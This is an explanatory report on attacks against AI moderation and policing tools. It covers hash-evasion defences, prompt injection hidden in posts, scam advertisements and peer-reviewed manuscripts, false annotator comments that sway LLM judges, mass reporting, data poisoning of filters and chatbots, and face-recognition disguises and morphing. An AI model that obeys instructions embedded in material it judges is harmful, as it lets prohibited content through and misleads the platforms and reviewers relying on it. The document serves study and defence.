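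EU lawmakers have been negotiating a permanent law on detection since the Commission proposed one in 2022. On 1 December 2026, 594 scientists urged them not to allow indiscriminate scanning of private messages. The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* reports that the scientists compared on-device scanning to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. The scientists support the European Parliament's position, which would limit scanning to suspects identified by a judicial authority.

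The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* answered an earlier version of the camera comparison by noting that on-device scanning would check only files leaving the device, not those stored on it. This correction is fair, but it makes little difference for people who send most of their photographs to friends or cloud storage. Hannah Swirsky of the IWF said that scanning only suspects is a mistake given the scale of abuse, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*.

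The temporary rules that allowed companies to scan messages lapsed again on 3 April 2026, and Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would keep scanning anyway. F-News' *EU-Chatkontrolle* reports that in July the EU opened the way for scanning unencrypted messages on providers' servers, but in early December it was still unclear whether the permanent law would extend to on-device scanning.

### Making matches harder to evade

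In *Double Down on Defense* (August 2026), Sun, Kim and colleagues proposed DualShield, a defence that works with existing hashes and needs no retraining. One part, smoothing, adds random noise to both the upload and the listed picture, compares them many times and takes the majority decision. A change that barely pushes one comparison over the threshold is less likely to shift the majority. The other part, hardening, slightly alters a picture before its owner publishes it, so that later copies match it more securely.

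Sun and colleagues tested eight hashes based on neural networks, including NeuralHash but not PhotoDNA or PDQ. The table gives average attack success rates.

| | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.6% | 20.6% |
| Smoothing only | 43.8% | 18.0% |
| Smoothing and hardening | 11.8% | 1.3% |

A photographer who wants to trace copies of her work can use both hardening and smoothing. A platform checking for known prohibited files can use only smoothing, because it cannot harden an abuse image that offenders have already shared. Smoothing alone barely reduced the success of black-box attacks (middle row).

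The averages also include a hash that matched every pair of unrelated pictures tested. Its perfect score is meaningless because no picture can evade a hash that matches everything. Without it, average white-box success against the full defence is about 13.5%. Most of the other hashes produced few or no false matches, but the researchers checked only 2,000 unrelated pairs for each, far too few to detect errors that occur once in millions or billions of pairs.

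DualShield also provides a certificate, which is a guarantee that no change below a certain size can turn a match into a non-match. The guarantee is based on random sampling, so it holds with 99.9% confidence for each pair of pictures. To measure a change, the researchers square the change in each of the picture's 786,432 colour values, add up the squares and take the square root. Each value runs from 0 to 1. The guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.3 on this measure. In an ordinary image file, where each value has 256 levels, an attacker would reach that limit by changing about 5,850 of the values (less than 1%) by one level each.

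The attacks in the test were far larger, with limits of 40, 90 and 180. White-box attacks on the full defence succeeded 0.09% of the time at 40, 4.6% at 90 and 30.8% at 180. Attacks at 180 also damaged the picture much more. These results are encouraging, but they apply only to the particular attacks tested. The certificate does not cover those attacks, or cropping, rotation or forged matches.

The defence also takes more computing power. Each decision needs 100 noisy comparisons between the upload and a listed picture, and a certificate needs 5,000 more. DualShield made some hashes worse at recognising ordinary edited copies. The worst affected missed 23.6% of them, up from 0.5% without it. If most people who re-upload prohibited files edit them by hand or not at all, a platform using that hash could let through more copies than before.

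## Instructions hidden in the material a model must judge

Platforms must still judge uploads that match no listed file, and some now give part of that work to large language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) treats the retirement of Perspective, the toxicity scorer described earlier, as part of this shift. Language models can follow a written policy, but that ability also makes them vulnerable to prompt injection when they work as moderators.

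### How a post can act as an instruction

When a platform changes its policy, it has to relabel the training examples for an older classifier and retrain it, which can take months. A language model reads the policy each time it makes a decision, so the operator can change the rules by editing a document. *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* (Willner, 2026) presents this as a great advantage. Willner co-founded a company that develops such a system, but the difference the paper describes is real.

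To get a verdict, the operator's software combines the policy, the post and a request for a decision into one text. The model calculates which words are likely to come next, and the software takes those words as the verdict. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), for example, the model returns its decision in a fixed format, and a further message prompts it for a short explanation and exact quotations from the policy.

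Suppose the cookery forum that bans pineapple switches to a language-model moderator. A member posts a pineapple recipe with a sentence claiming that the forum's staff have already approved it. The old classifier would process that sentence as a few more tokens, which might change the score slightly. The language model is trained to follow instructions and use information in its input, so it may treat the sentence as a message from the forum. It receives the policy and the sentence in the same sequence of tokens and has no reliable way to tell who wrote each one.

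The recipe can use the word "pineapple" openly, unlike in an evasion attack, and the member can add the same sentence to any other post. If the model also reads comments, other people could add text there to try to get the post removed.

### Where platforms use language models

*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, divides moderation into four stages and describes how language models are used at each. The first stage is labelling, where models label the examples that train other classifiers. In one experiment the survey cites, three models voted on each label and produced 48,330 labels for media bias. A text that manipulated two of the three models would enter the training data with the wrong label. One wrong label among 48,330 would have almost no effect, so an attacker would need many such texts.

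The next stage is detection. Running a large model on every post is slow and expensive, so platforms tend to send easy cases to small models and keep the large one for sarcasm, coded abuse and other doubtful posts. If an attacker manipulates the verdict at this stage, a prohibited post goes online.

During review and appeals, models summarise evidence for human moderators, draft explanations and can handle the first stage of an appeal, in which the user argues against the decision. A manipulated summary could omit the part of a video that breaks the rules, and a busy moderator might approve the video without watching it. Help Net Security's April 2026 article on the survey, *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, mentions research showing that moderators accept wrong explanations more often when a model has written them fluently.

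The last stage is auditing, in which models check past decisions for bias and inconsistency. An auditing model that reads the same post may follow the same hidden instruction and confirm the original mistake.

The headline's claim that language models are "embedded at every stage" is stronger than the survey can support. Kath and colleagues reviewed published research, some of it on classifying financial texts, and did not count how many platforms use a model at any stage.

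### A scam advertisement

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve the advertisement, hidden from visitors in various ways. Some of the hidden text included a claim that a compliance team had already checked the advertisement. Unit 42 thinks the attackers varied their methods so that at least one would get through. Limiting how often an advertiser can submit would not help much, because all 24 attempts arrive in one submission.

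The case is evidence only of an attempt. Unit 42 calls it the first real-world "bypass" of AI advertisement review in a heading, but says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on a deployed system.

Attempts to get past content moderation made up 9.5% of the injections in Unit 42's data. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce something irrelevant, such as a recipe, often as a joke or a protest against automated copying of websites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found 12,075 injections on 9,676 web pages, but those pages came from only 285 hosts, so the number of people responsible may be much smaller than the totals suggest. These figures count attempts and don't show how often the injections worked. Google searched 2–3 billion pages a month for similar text but left out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect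 prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. It is therefore unclear how often people try this in ordinary social media posts.

### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Academic peer review provides better evidence of what hidden instructions can do. Some reviewers give papers to chatbots, often against the rules, and authors want favourable reviews. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. Most contained instructions to write a positive review or recommend acceptance, and three included a detailed outline of strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

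Lin searched for particular phrases, so the count is a minimum. Authors could also have put instructions in the version they sent to a conference and removed them before posting the paper publicly. But the search did not establish that the instructions in any of the 18 papers had influenced a review.

One author planned to withdraw a paper. Another defended the hidden instructions as a way to catch "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions all favoured the author, whereas a real trap would use a neutral instruction that only exposed the reviewer.

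Publishers had no common policy. Of 100 leading medical journals in a study that Lin cites, 46% banned AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. A ban does not protect a journal if its reviewers use AI anyway. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence added an official AI review to the human ones for its 2026 conference. The AI review gave no score, so a hidden instruction could distort only its text.

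The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) then set the kind of neutral trap that Lin had described. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling a language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. An honest reviewer who happened to use 100 phrases from the list would have about a 1 in 3 million chance of using both chosen ones.

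The organisers found signs of the trap in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. They checked each review by hand and rejected 497 papers connected to those reviewers. In earlier tests, most models had followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

This is strong field evidence that hidden text can change what a model writes, but weaker evidence that it can change a verdict, because adding two phrases does not conflict with anything the reviewer asked for. When Lin explicitly asked a chatbot for criticism, hidden instructions to be positive had no effect. The 795 reviews also do not show how often the hidden instructions worked, because a review would look like any other if the model ignored the instruction or the reviewer deleted the phrases.

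The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) used a similar trap in 2026, and it misled at least one reviewer. Sören Auer found the hidden instructions after converting a paper to another file format, assumed the authors had planted them and initially rejected the paper, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). He withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading other reviewers' discussion of it. A journal that automatically treated hidden text as proof of misconduct could make the same mistake with many papers.

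### Tests of changed verdicts

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, measured how hidden instructions affect a model's verdict on a paper. They had 13 language models score papers from 0 to 5 on seven criteria, for a total out of 35, and tested 15 kinds of hidden text. Eight freely available models scored 200 documents, including 30 conference templates that contained no research. Five commercial models scored 50 of the 200. The models received the marking rules separately from the paper and had to answer in a fixed format.

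One attack raised Mistral Small's average total by about 14 points, enough to move a paper with 13 points from "weak reject" to "accept". Decisions flipped in up to 86% of cases on the freely available models. Size did not predict which models would resist. Scores from Qwen 3, with 30 billion parameters, rose by about two points at most, while those from Gemma 3, with 27 billion, rose by more than 13. GPT-5 was nearly unaffected. Some attacks backfired. For example, hidden claims that other people admired the paper lowered Falcon 3's score by about four points.

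A higher score does not always mean that the model followed the hidden text. Tulu 3 raised scores by about 7.2 points under several quite different attacks, which suggests that it was defaulting to a standard answer. The researchers also converted the files with software that extracted the hidden text, so their figures do not account for systems in which that text would never reach the model.

A model can appear robust to prompt injection only because it does its task badly. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that simple injections strongly affected most models, and that those that seemed unaffected had often failed to follow the required output format. The models also rated papers more favourably than human reviewers did even without an injection, and if a model already accepts nearly every paper, an attacker has few rejections to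 reverse.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested how language models judge hate speech when the manipulation is in an annotator's comment instead of the post. The model judged a post, received a comment, supposedly from a human annotator, that argued for the wrong answer, and judged the post again. Some comments only contradicted the model. Others proposed a different definition of hate speech, gave a misleading explanation of the post, or did both. The table shows accuracy on one of the study's two collections of posts, with hateful and harmless posts weighted equally.

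| Model | Before any comment | After simple contradiction | After the most damaging comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 52.2% | 22.3% |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 were almost equally accurate at first, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed a large difference between them. For most models, false comments were more effective at getting harmless posts flagged than at getting hateful ones cleared, but the opposite was true for Llama 3.1. Part of the damage may come from asking the model to reconsider at all, because GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14% when a neutral request followed a false comment.

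Ordinary users cannot normally pose as annotators. But if a platform lets users argue with a language model during an appeal, their words enter the conversation at a similar point to an annotator's. The model might give users' words less weight, though this experiment did not test that.

### How well the defences hold

Many services simply join their own instructions to the user's document, according to *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on detecting manipulated manuscripts. An operator can instead put the policy in a separate field, and developers can train models to give that field priority. The model still receives everything as one sequence, so the separation depends on training and can fail. Sahoo and colleagues kept the rules separate from the paper in every test, and several models still gave much higher scores. GPT-5's result is encouraging, but the test used 15 general attacks and did not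 search for that model's particular weaknesses. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of this research, cites a test in which the operator's choice of prompt template also changed robustness, by up to 40 percentage points.

Another defense is to remove invisible text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden text in documents, attributes the problem to a mismatch between what a person sees and what the software extracts. Lin recommends comparing the extracted text with text read from an image of the page, since any difference may reveal something hidden. The comparison is only as reliable as the text recognition and could be expensive at scale. Web pages also contain legitimate text that most visitors never see, such as picture descriptions for blind people, so a platform cannot treat every difference as an attack.

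The comparison cannot find instructions that are visible. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of injections were in plain text, sometimes in a page footer that few people read. It also cannot stop an author from rewording a document to appeal to the model. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) improved the outcome for more than half of the papers that an AI reviewer had recommended rejecting, just by rephrasing the abstract.

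Operators can also restrict the model to a few permitted answers. This stops an injection from making it write abuse or reveal its instructions, but an attacker who wants a post approved needs only the answer "allow", which has to be one of the options. Operators can ask the model to quote the policy so that a reviewer has something to check, but the model can produce a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it reached the decision.

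Adding models helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose an injection has a 30% chance of working on each of seven models and the majority decides. If the models fail independently, the injection changes the majority decision about 12.6% of the time. If the same injections work on all seven, it does so 30% of the time. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) found that between 50.5% and 62.6% of attacks also worked on models of a different design, so real failures are far from independent. A seven-model committee also costs much more to run, which is a serious problem for platforms that already avoid using one large model on every post.

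Adaptive attacks are harder to stop. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes a test in which software repeatedly altered an injection and kept the versions that worked best. This attack succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against a small version of Gemma 3. Attackers evaded individual defences 32% to 67% of the time, while committees of seven different models cut the success rate to as low as 10% to 19%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filters for suspicious wording let many of these attacks through, and that combining defences helped but did not solve the problem. An attacker may not need to practise on the real system. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) describes an attack that improves its hidden text over several rounds against a simulated reviewer.

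Human reviewers can catch a manipulated verdict only if they see the item. An instruction that succeeds in getting a post approved keeps that post out of the review queue, so the platform would also have to check some of the posts its model approved. If one approved post in 10,000 contained a successful injection, reviewers would need to look at about 6,900 random posts to have a 50% chance of finding one. They would probably find more by starting with items whose extracted text differs from what appears on screen, though they would still miss instructions that are visible there.

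## Manipulating reports, appeals and training data

People who want a rival's lawful post removed can report it, send reviewers more reports than they have time to read, or supply false labels that train a filter to misclassify posts. These attacks leave the post itself unchanged, so defences that clean up or re-examine it do little to stop them.

### Mass reporting

A platform can reasonably treat many user reports about a post as a stronger sign than one report that the post may break the rules, unless the reporters are working together. Meta calls such coordinated reporting "mass reporting" and began developing a policy against it in early 2021, according to Nimmo, Agranovich and colleagues (2022), in *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report*.

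In July 2021, Facebook removed E47, a Vietnamese group that mobilised its members to report posts they disliked (Pearson, *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*). That December, Meta announced that it had removed a separate Vietnamese network, which had falsely reported activists and other government critics. Its members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against their targets (Gleicher, 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report*). They used mostly real accounts and duplicates, so a search for fake identities alone would have missed many of them.

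Meta disclosed three more cases over the next 14 months. According to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022), a network in Russia repeatedly reported people there and in Ukraine for invented violations. The network had about 200 accounts and did most of its planning in a cooking-themed Facebook group with about 50 members, Euronews (2022) reported.

The Indonesian case was much larger, with about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages. Most of the reports were about people in Indonesia, primarily in the Wahhabi Muslim community, and alleged offences from bullying to terrorism. Members replaced letters with numbers when they discussed their targets, as people do to get past text filters. Some also created fake accounts in a real person's name, then reported the real person as the impostor.

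The last case was a network in Bolivia that *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Gleicher, 2023) linked to the government and the ruling party. The network mass-reported the opposition and used fake accounts to support the government. It operated on Facebook and at least six other services, so no single company could see all of it.

Meta's summaries don't include the number of posts or accounts removed because of these false reports, so thousands of complaints may have achieved nothing. The cases include only networks that Meta caught, and they are more than three years old. The newest quarterly threat report that Meta (2025) listed in August 2025 covered the first three months of that year, and the company said it was changing the format. It is therefore hard to judge how common mass reporting is in 2026.

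In *Attacks against machine learning*, Elie Bursztein, a security researcher at Google, warned that "any feedback mechanism will be weaponized to attack legitimate users and content" (Bursztein, 2018). His examples include a group of users of the forum 4chan who gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings in 2017. He advised platforms never to let reports lead directly to a penalty, and to check first whether they are genuine and what other evidence exists. Checking delays action, which is hardest on victims of real abuse who have no evidence except the report.

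### Deciding which reporters to trust

A platform can also give more weight to reports from people whose past reports were accurate. Suppose it multiplies each report by the share of the sender's earlier reports that moderators upheld. One report each from fifty attackers with a 2% record would then count as much as a single report from someone with a perfect record.

When a platform weights reports by each user's record, newcomers have no record to judge, and a patient attacker can earn a good one. The system also penalises people who understand abuse that moderators don't. Someone who reports threats written in a local slang may be right every time and still have most of the reports rejected, which makes later ones count for less.

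Honest reporters can be biased, too. *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025) cites earlier work in which people were more likely to report a statement as false if it opposed their politics, even when it was accurate. A sincere partisan's reporting record could therefore resemble that of someone in a mass-reporting network.

On X's Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to posts, others rate the notes, and a filter is supposed to exclude unreliable raters. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that this filter can fail, which lets coordinated raters suppress notes. A sharp fall in published notes favouring one side could be a sign of an attack, but the algorithm can be wrong about which side a note favours.

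### False copyright notices

A copyright notice can be more effective for an attacker than an ordinary report, because the platform has a legal reason to act before it investigates. American law protects platforms from liability for what users upload if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing material after a valid notice. A platform that investigates each notice first risks losing that protection.

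In a 2019 lawsuit, YouTube accused a man in Nebraska of sending false notices against people who posted Minecraft videos and demanding money to withdraw the notices. He settled and apologised. In a 2023 lawsuit, Google alleged that a group had used dozens of accounts to send false notices against more than 100,000 web addresses, many of which belonged to the group's competitors. Both cases were about money, but anyone who wants to suppress a critic can use the same procedure.

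An uploader can object by filing a formal counter-notice, but it must include their name, address and telephone number, which the platform passes to the accuser. The platform then normally waits at least ten business days before restoring the material. An activist who publishes anonymously may give up the video rather than reveal their identity, and a journalist's story about an election may not be restored until after the vote.

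### Flooding the review queue

Meta's summaries describe attempts to silence particular people but don't mention any attempt to overwhelm its reviewers. A flood of reports could probably still do a lot of damage, because false positives from the filter already take up so much of the reviewers' time.

Suppose a team can review 10,000 reports a day and normally receives 9,500. An attacker adds 1,500 false reports a day, so the team falls behind by 1,000 a day. After a month it has a backlog of 30,000, or three days' work. When the false reports stop, the team can clear only 500 old reports a day, so it needs another 60 days to catch up. A 16% rise in reports for one month has therefore slowed every decision for three months. The team could instead keep pace by spending 9% less time on each report, but it would make more mistakes.

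Grouping reports about the same post is the easiest defence, because a thousand complaints about one activist's video then require only one decision. But grouping can repeat a mistaken first decision, as with Meta's duplicate legal notices, and it doesn't help when the reports are spread across thousands of different posts. Ranking reports by severity helps only if the platform estimates severity itself. If it relies on what reporters allege, the platform will review false claims of terrorism before true claims of harassment.

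Platforms can also limit how many reports an account may send. Lowering the limit from 100 reports a day to ten raises the number of accounts the attacker in the example needs from 15 to 150. But a low limit would badly hurt some honest users. Nimmo and colleagues also describe a network of about 300 accounts in India that mass-harassed activists, comedians and other public figures. With a limit of ten reports a day, one of its targets could need a month to report every account.

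Respondents in *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) wanted protection from malicious reports but warned that restricting reporting too tightly could stifle expression.

### Appeals

The most direct remedy for a successful false report is an appeal to a human reviewer, who can judge the post itself and disregard how many people complained about it. But appeals join the same queues as reports, so a flood of false reports delays appeals too, and the user's post or account may stay down in the meantime.

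Language models can be persuaded to abandon correct decisions, which makes it risky to use them to save time on appeals. Lu and colleagues found that false annotator comments sharply reduced models' accuracy on hate speech. When they added a second comment with a different argument, accuracy fell by a further 18.3% on average for GPT-5.1 and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B. Each additional round of argument that a platform allows may therefore make its model less reliable.

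The researchers tested three defences, two of which show the difficulty well. In the first, the model also received a comment that argued for the correct answer. In the second, they asked the model to judge the post afresh, without relying on the earlier feedback. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on one collection of posts:

| | Hateful posts judged correctly | Harmless posts judged correctly | Average |
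|---|---|---|---|
| Before any comment | 85.2% | 66.6% | 75.9% |
| After the false comment | 38.1% | 6.4% | 22.3% |
| With an opposing comment | 99.8% | 7.6% | 53.7% |
| After a request to judge afresh | 41.6% | 47.0% | 44.3% |

The opposing comment has the better average only because the model then called almost everything hateful, so someone appealing the wrongful removal of a harmless post would nearly always lose. A real platform also wouldn't know which answer to argue for. Asking the model to judge afresh is fairer to that person, but the model then misses most of the hateful posts.

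### How false votes move a filter

The attacks described so far influence one decision at a time. If the platform trains a model on users' votes, an attacker can also influence later decisions about items that nobody has reported.

Suppose an email filter classifies messages only by how many links they contain. It learns from 800 messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. If more than half of the messages with a given number of links were marked as spam, it blocks new messages with that number of links. Attackers then vote "not spam" on 30 of the spam messages that contain three links.

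| Links | Spam | Legitimate | Share marked as spam | Share after the false votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 190 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 40 | 160 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 45% |
| 4 | 180 | 20 | 90% | 90% |

The filter used to block messages with three or more links, but after retraining it blocks only those with four. Fewer than 4% of the labels were false, yet on similar mail the filter's catch rate drops from 300 of 350 spam messages (86%) to 180 (51%). The false votes had this effect because three-link messages were close to the boundary. Thirty false votes on four-link messages would have lowered the share of them labeled spam only to 75%, and the filter would still have blocked them.

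Between late November 2017 and early 2018, Google saw spammers make at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", according to Bursztein. He doesn't say whether any worked. Gmail also used sender reputation and several other classifiers, so an attacker who skewed one part would still have had to get past the rest.

Ten years earlier, researchers had shown that an attacker could push a filter in the opposite direction, so that it blocked legitimate mail. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), studied SpamBayes, which gives each word a score:

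word score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

A word that appears in two of 5,000 legitimate messages and none of 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0. If 100 new spam messages all contain the word, it then appears in 1.96% of spam and 0.04% of legitimate mail. Its score rises to 0.98, making an innocent but uncommon word strong evidence of spam.

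Nelson and colleagues put tens of thousands of ordinary words into each attack message. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes misjudged 36% of legitimate messages, enough to make many people switch it off. The attack was conspicuous, since at 2% of the messages it contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A second attack targeted a single expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. In a test with only 20 targets, correctly guessing 30% of the message's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of them.

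### Protecting the training data

Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that trained the filter with and without each new message and discarded any message that harmed the filter's performance too much. It caught every broad attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not distinguish the targeted attack from ordinary spam, because that attack would do no damage until the competitor's bid arrived.

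Bursztein recommends a similar check on the whole model. Before launch, a new version must correctly classify a fixed "golden" set of examples that attackers can't influence. Overall accuracy on such a test could be misleading. In the link example, the catch rate falls by 35 percentage points, but accuracy falls only from 81% to 76% because the skewed filter also stops blocking 80 legitimate messages. A platform therefore has to measure each kind of error separately. It also has to keep adding new examples, or the test will miss damage to communities and topics absent from the original set.

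He also suggests comparing the new model's decisions with the old one's on the same traffic, and limiting how many training examples any user can supply. A large difference between their decisions may have an innocent cause, such as a sudden news event, so investigating it can delay a useful update. The limit reduces attackers' influence, but it also reduces that of the honest users who report the most, and attackers can get around it by using more accounts.

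Delaying retraining gives the platform time to find coordinated accounts and discard their votes. Meanwhile, the filter keeps making mistakes that honest users have already corrected, and a small business whose newsletter goes to spam may wait weeks for a fix.

Newer research suggests that the damage from mislabelled training data depends heavily on the type of model and the choice of target. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites work in which relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate significantly reduced detection. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), by contrast, flipping 20% of the labels in a collection of handwritten digits lowered one simple model's accuracy by about seven percentage points. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one.

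Targeted corruption can be far more efficient. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that corrupting about 1% of the training data for a regularly retrained chatbot safety classifier could make it flag up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless text. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one ordinary user's up and down votes could change the answers that a language model trained on user feedback gave everyone, and could make it spread false financial news.

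None of these experiments corrupted the moderation data of a working social media platform, so Gmail remains the clearest real-world case. Reaching the 1% figures is also not necessarily easy. One percent of 10,000 messages is 100, but if a platform trains on 100 million votes, an attacker would have to get it to accept a million false ones, unless they could be concentrated on a narrow subject.

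### Wrong entries in shared hash lists

Shared hash lists can spread one bad label to many companies. Such lists exist for child abuse material and for terrorist material, and an industry body, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, runs one for the latter. An attacker who got a lawful picture's hash onto a list wouldn't need to forge a match, because every ordinary copy of the picture would match. Adding the hash by honest mistake would have the same effect. This risk is inferred from how the lists work, not from a known attack.

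Companies can't tell from the codes alone whether an entry is wrong. Several platforms may remove the same photograph and appear to confirm one another's judgement when they all relied on a single entry.

Most of the checking therefore has to happen before an entry is distributed. IWF analysts look at the material first, and an outside audit commissioned by NCMEC confirmed more than 99.9% of the files it examined. Even a very low error rate leaves some wrong entries in a large list. If one in 10,000 of the IWF's 317,101 additions in 2025 were wrong, about 32 entries would be wrong. A wrongly listed private photograph might never match anything, while a popular meme could produce thousands of false matches in a day.

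A platform can catch such errors by having a person look at the first few matches for each new entry before it blocks the rest automatically. But this exposes more reviewers to abuse images and gives real abuse material more time to spread. If the entry is wrong, the platform also has to tell the list's owner, the owner has to tell every other member, and each member has to restore the posts and accounts it removed. A successful appeal to one company doesn't by itself correct the shared list, so another platform may still remove the same user's account.

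## Law-enforcement tools

A mistake in a platform's filter can become a police matter, because NCMEC passes companies' reports of apparent child abuse material on to investigators. Police forces also use their own AI systems.

| Tool | What enters | What comes out | Who gains from an error | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | A face from a camera or document | At a gate, a yes or no; in an investigation, a ranked list of candidates | A suspect the software misses, or a traveller using a shared passport | Usually an officer in an investigation; at a gate, often nobody unless it rejects the traveller |
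| Number-plate reader | A picture of a passing vehicle | The plate's text, the time and place, and any match with a list of wanted vehicles | A driver with an altered or copied plate | The officer, if he compares the car with the record before stopping it |
| Gunshot detection | Sound from street microphones | A location and a judgement that the sound was or wasn't a shot | Someone whose shot goes unreported | Often a reviewer who listens to the recording |
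| Sorting of child-abuse reports | Reports from companies and the public | A queue ordered by urgency | An offender whose report waits | Analysts and police, once they reach it |
| Test for fabricated evidence | A photograph, video or recording | A score for how likely it is to be fake | Someone who wants a real item dismissed or a fake accepted | An investigator or an expert witness |
| AI-drafted police report | Sound from an officer's body camera | A draft account of the incident | Whoever the wrong account favours | The officer who signs it |

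An adversary can deceive the model by changing what reaches the camera or microphone, break into the system that holds its data, or send its users so many false or useless reports that they miss the real ones. Each attack needs a different defence, because even a face-recognition model that resists every disguise does not protect against someone who has an officer's password.

### Disguised faces

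In an investigation, face-recognition software turns a face from a security camera into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of stored photographs, such as mugshots. Avoiding recognition is usually easier than passing as somebody else, because it only requires a person to look unlike their own stored photograph, while an impersonator has to look like one particular photograph.

The best-known attack on facial-recognition software is described in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). Sharif and colleagues printed calculated patterns on spectacle frames, and the models either failed to recognise the wearer or misidentified the wearer as someone else. It was a white-box attack, and in the physical tests the models chose among at most 143 people. The Belfer Center report compared such attacks to cutting or dyeing one's hair to avoid the police.

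The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since tested software meant to detect false or altered faces, which specialists call presentation attacks. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) ran 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 ordinary ones. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion. The table shows the lowest share of attacks that any algorithm missed while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary faces.

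| Type of attack | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or picture on a tablet | 0% | 0.9% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Protective face mask | Not tested | 0% |
| The hardest type, which NIST did not name | 13% | 62% |

Each figure comes from whichever algorithm did best on that attack, so a police force could not buy one product with all these results. Only a small percentage of the algorithms did notably well. The developers also had an advantage because descriptions of every attack were already public. But averaging the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms beat the best single one on every impersonation attack and most evasion attacks.

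A system can detect a disguise without identifying the person wearing it. A bank can refuse a customer whose face is covered, but the police can't stop everyone in a surgical mask.

### From the laboratory to a street camera

Ngan and colleagues used stored images that each showed one cooperative person with a neutral expression, near the centre of the picture. These conditions resemble those at a passport office or on a bank's login page. A street camera may instead record a pedestrian from above, in poor light, with half the face hidden behind someone else.

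Those conditions make recognition less accurate even without an attack, so the system may miss a wanted man who isn't trying to evade it. They also make a calculated attack harder. A pattern designed for one model and one angle has to keep working as the wearer moves, and he probably doesn't know which software the police use, which photograph of him they hold or where they set the match threshold.

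Suppose a disguise works on 90% of video frames and the software examines 30. If the frames were independent, the disguise would work on all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Neighbouring frames are very similar, so the real chance would be higher. An officer who watches the footage later may also notice a disguise that the software missed.

The 62% in NIST's test is how often the best detector missed one kind of disguise in good pictures. The test did not measure whether a face-recognition system would still have identified the wearer. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often a fugitive would get past a street camera.

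### One passport for two people

Criminals do use another attack on face recognition, called morphing. A morph is a photograph that blends two people's faces and resembles both. If a passport office accepts one from an applicant, it issues a genuine passport that either person can use without a disguise. Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* that a border officer will see the resemblance and a face-recognition gate will probably score it highly enough to let the traveller through.

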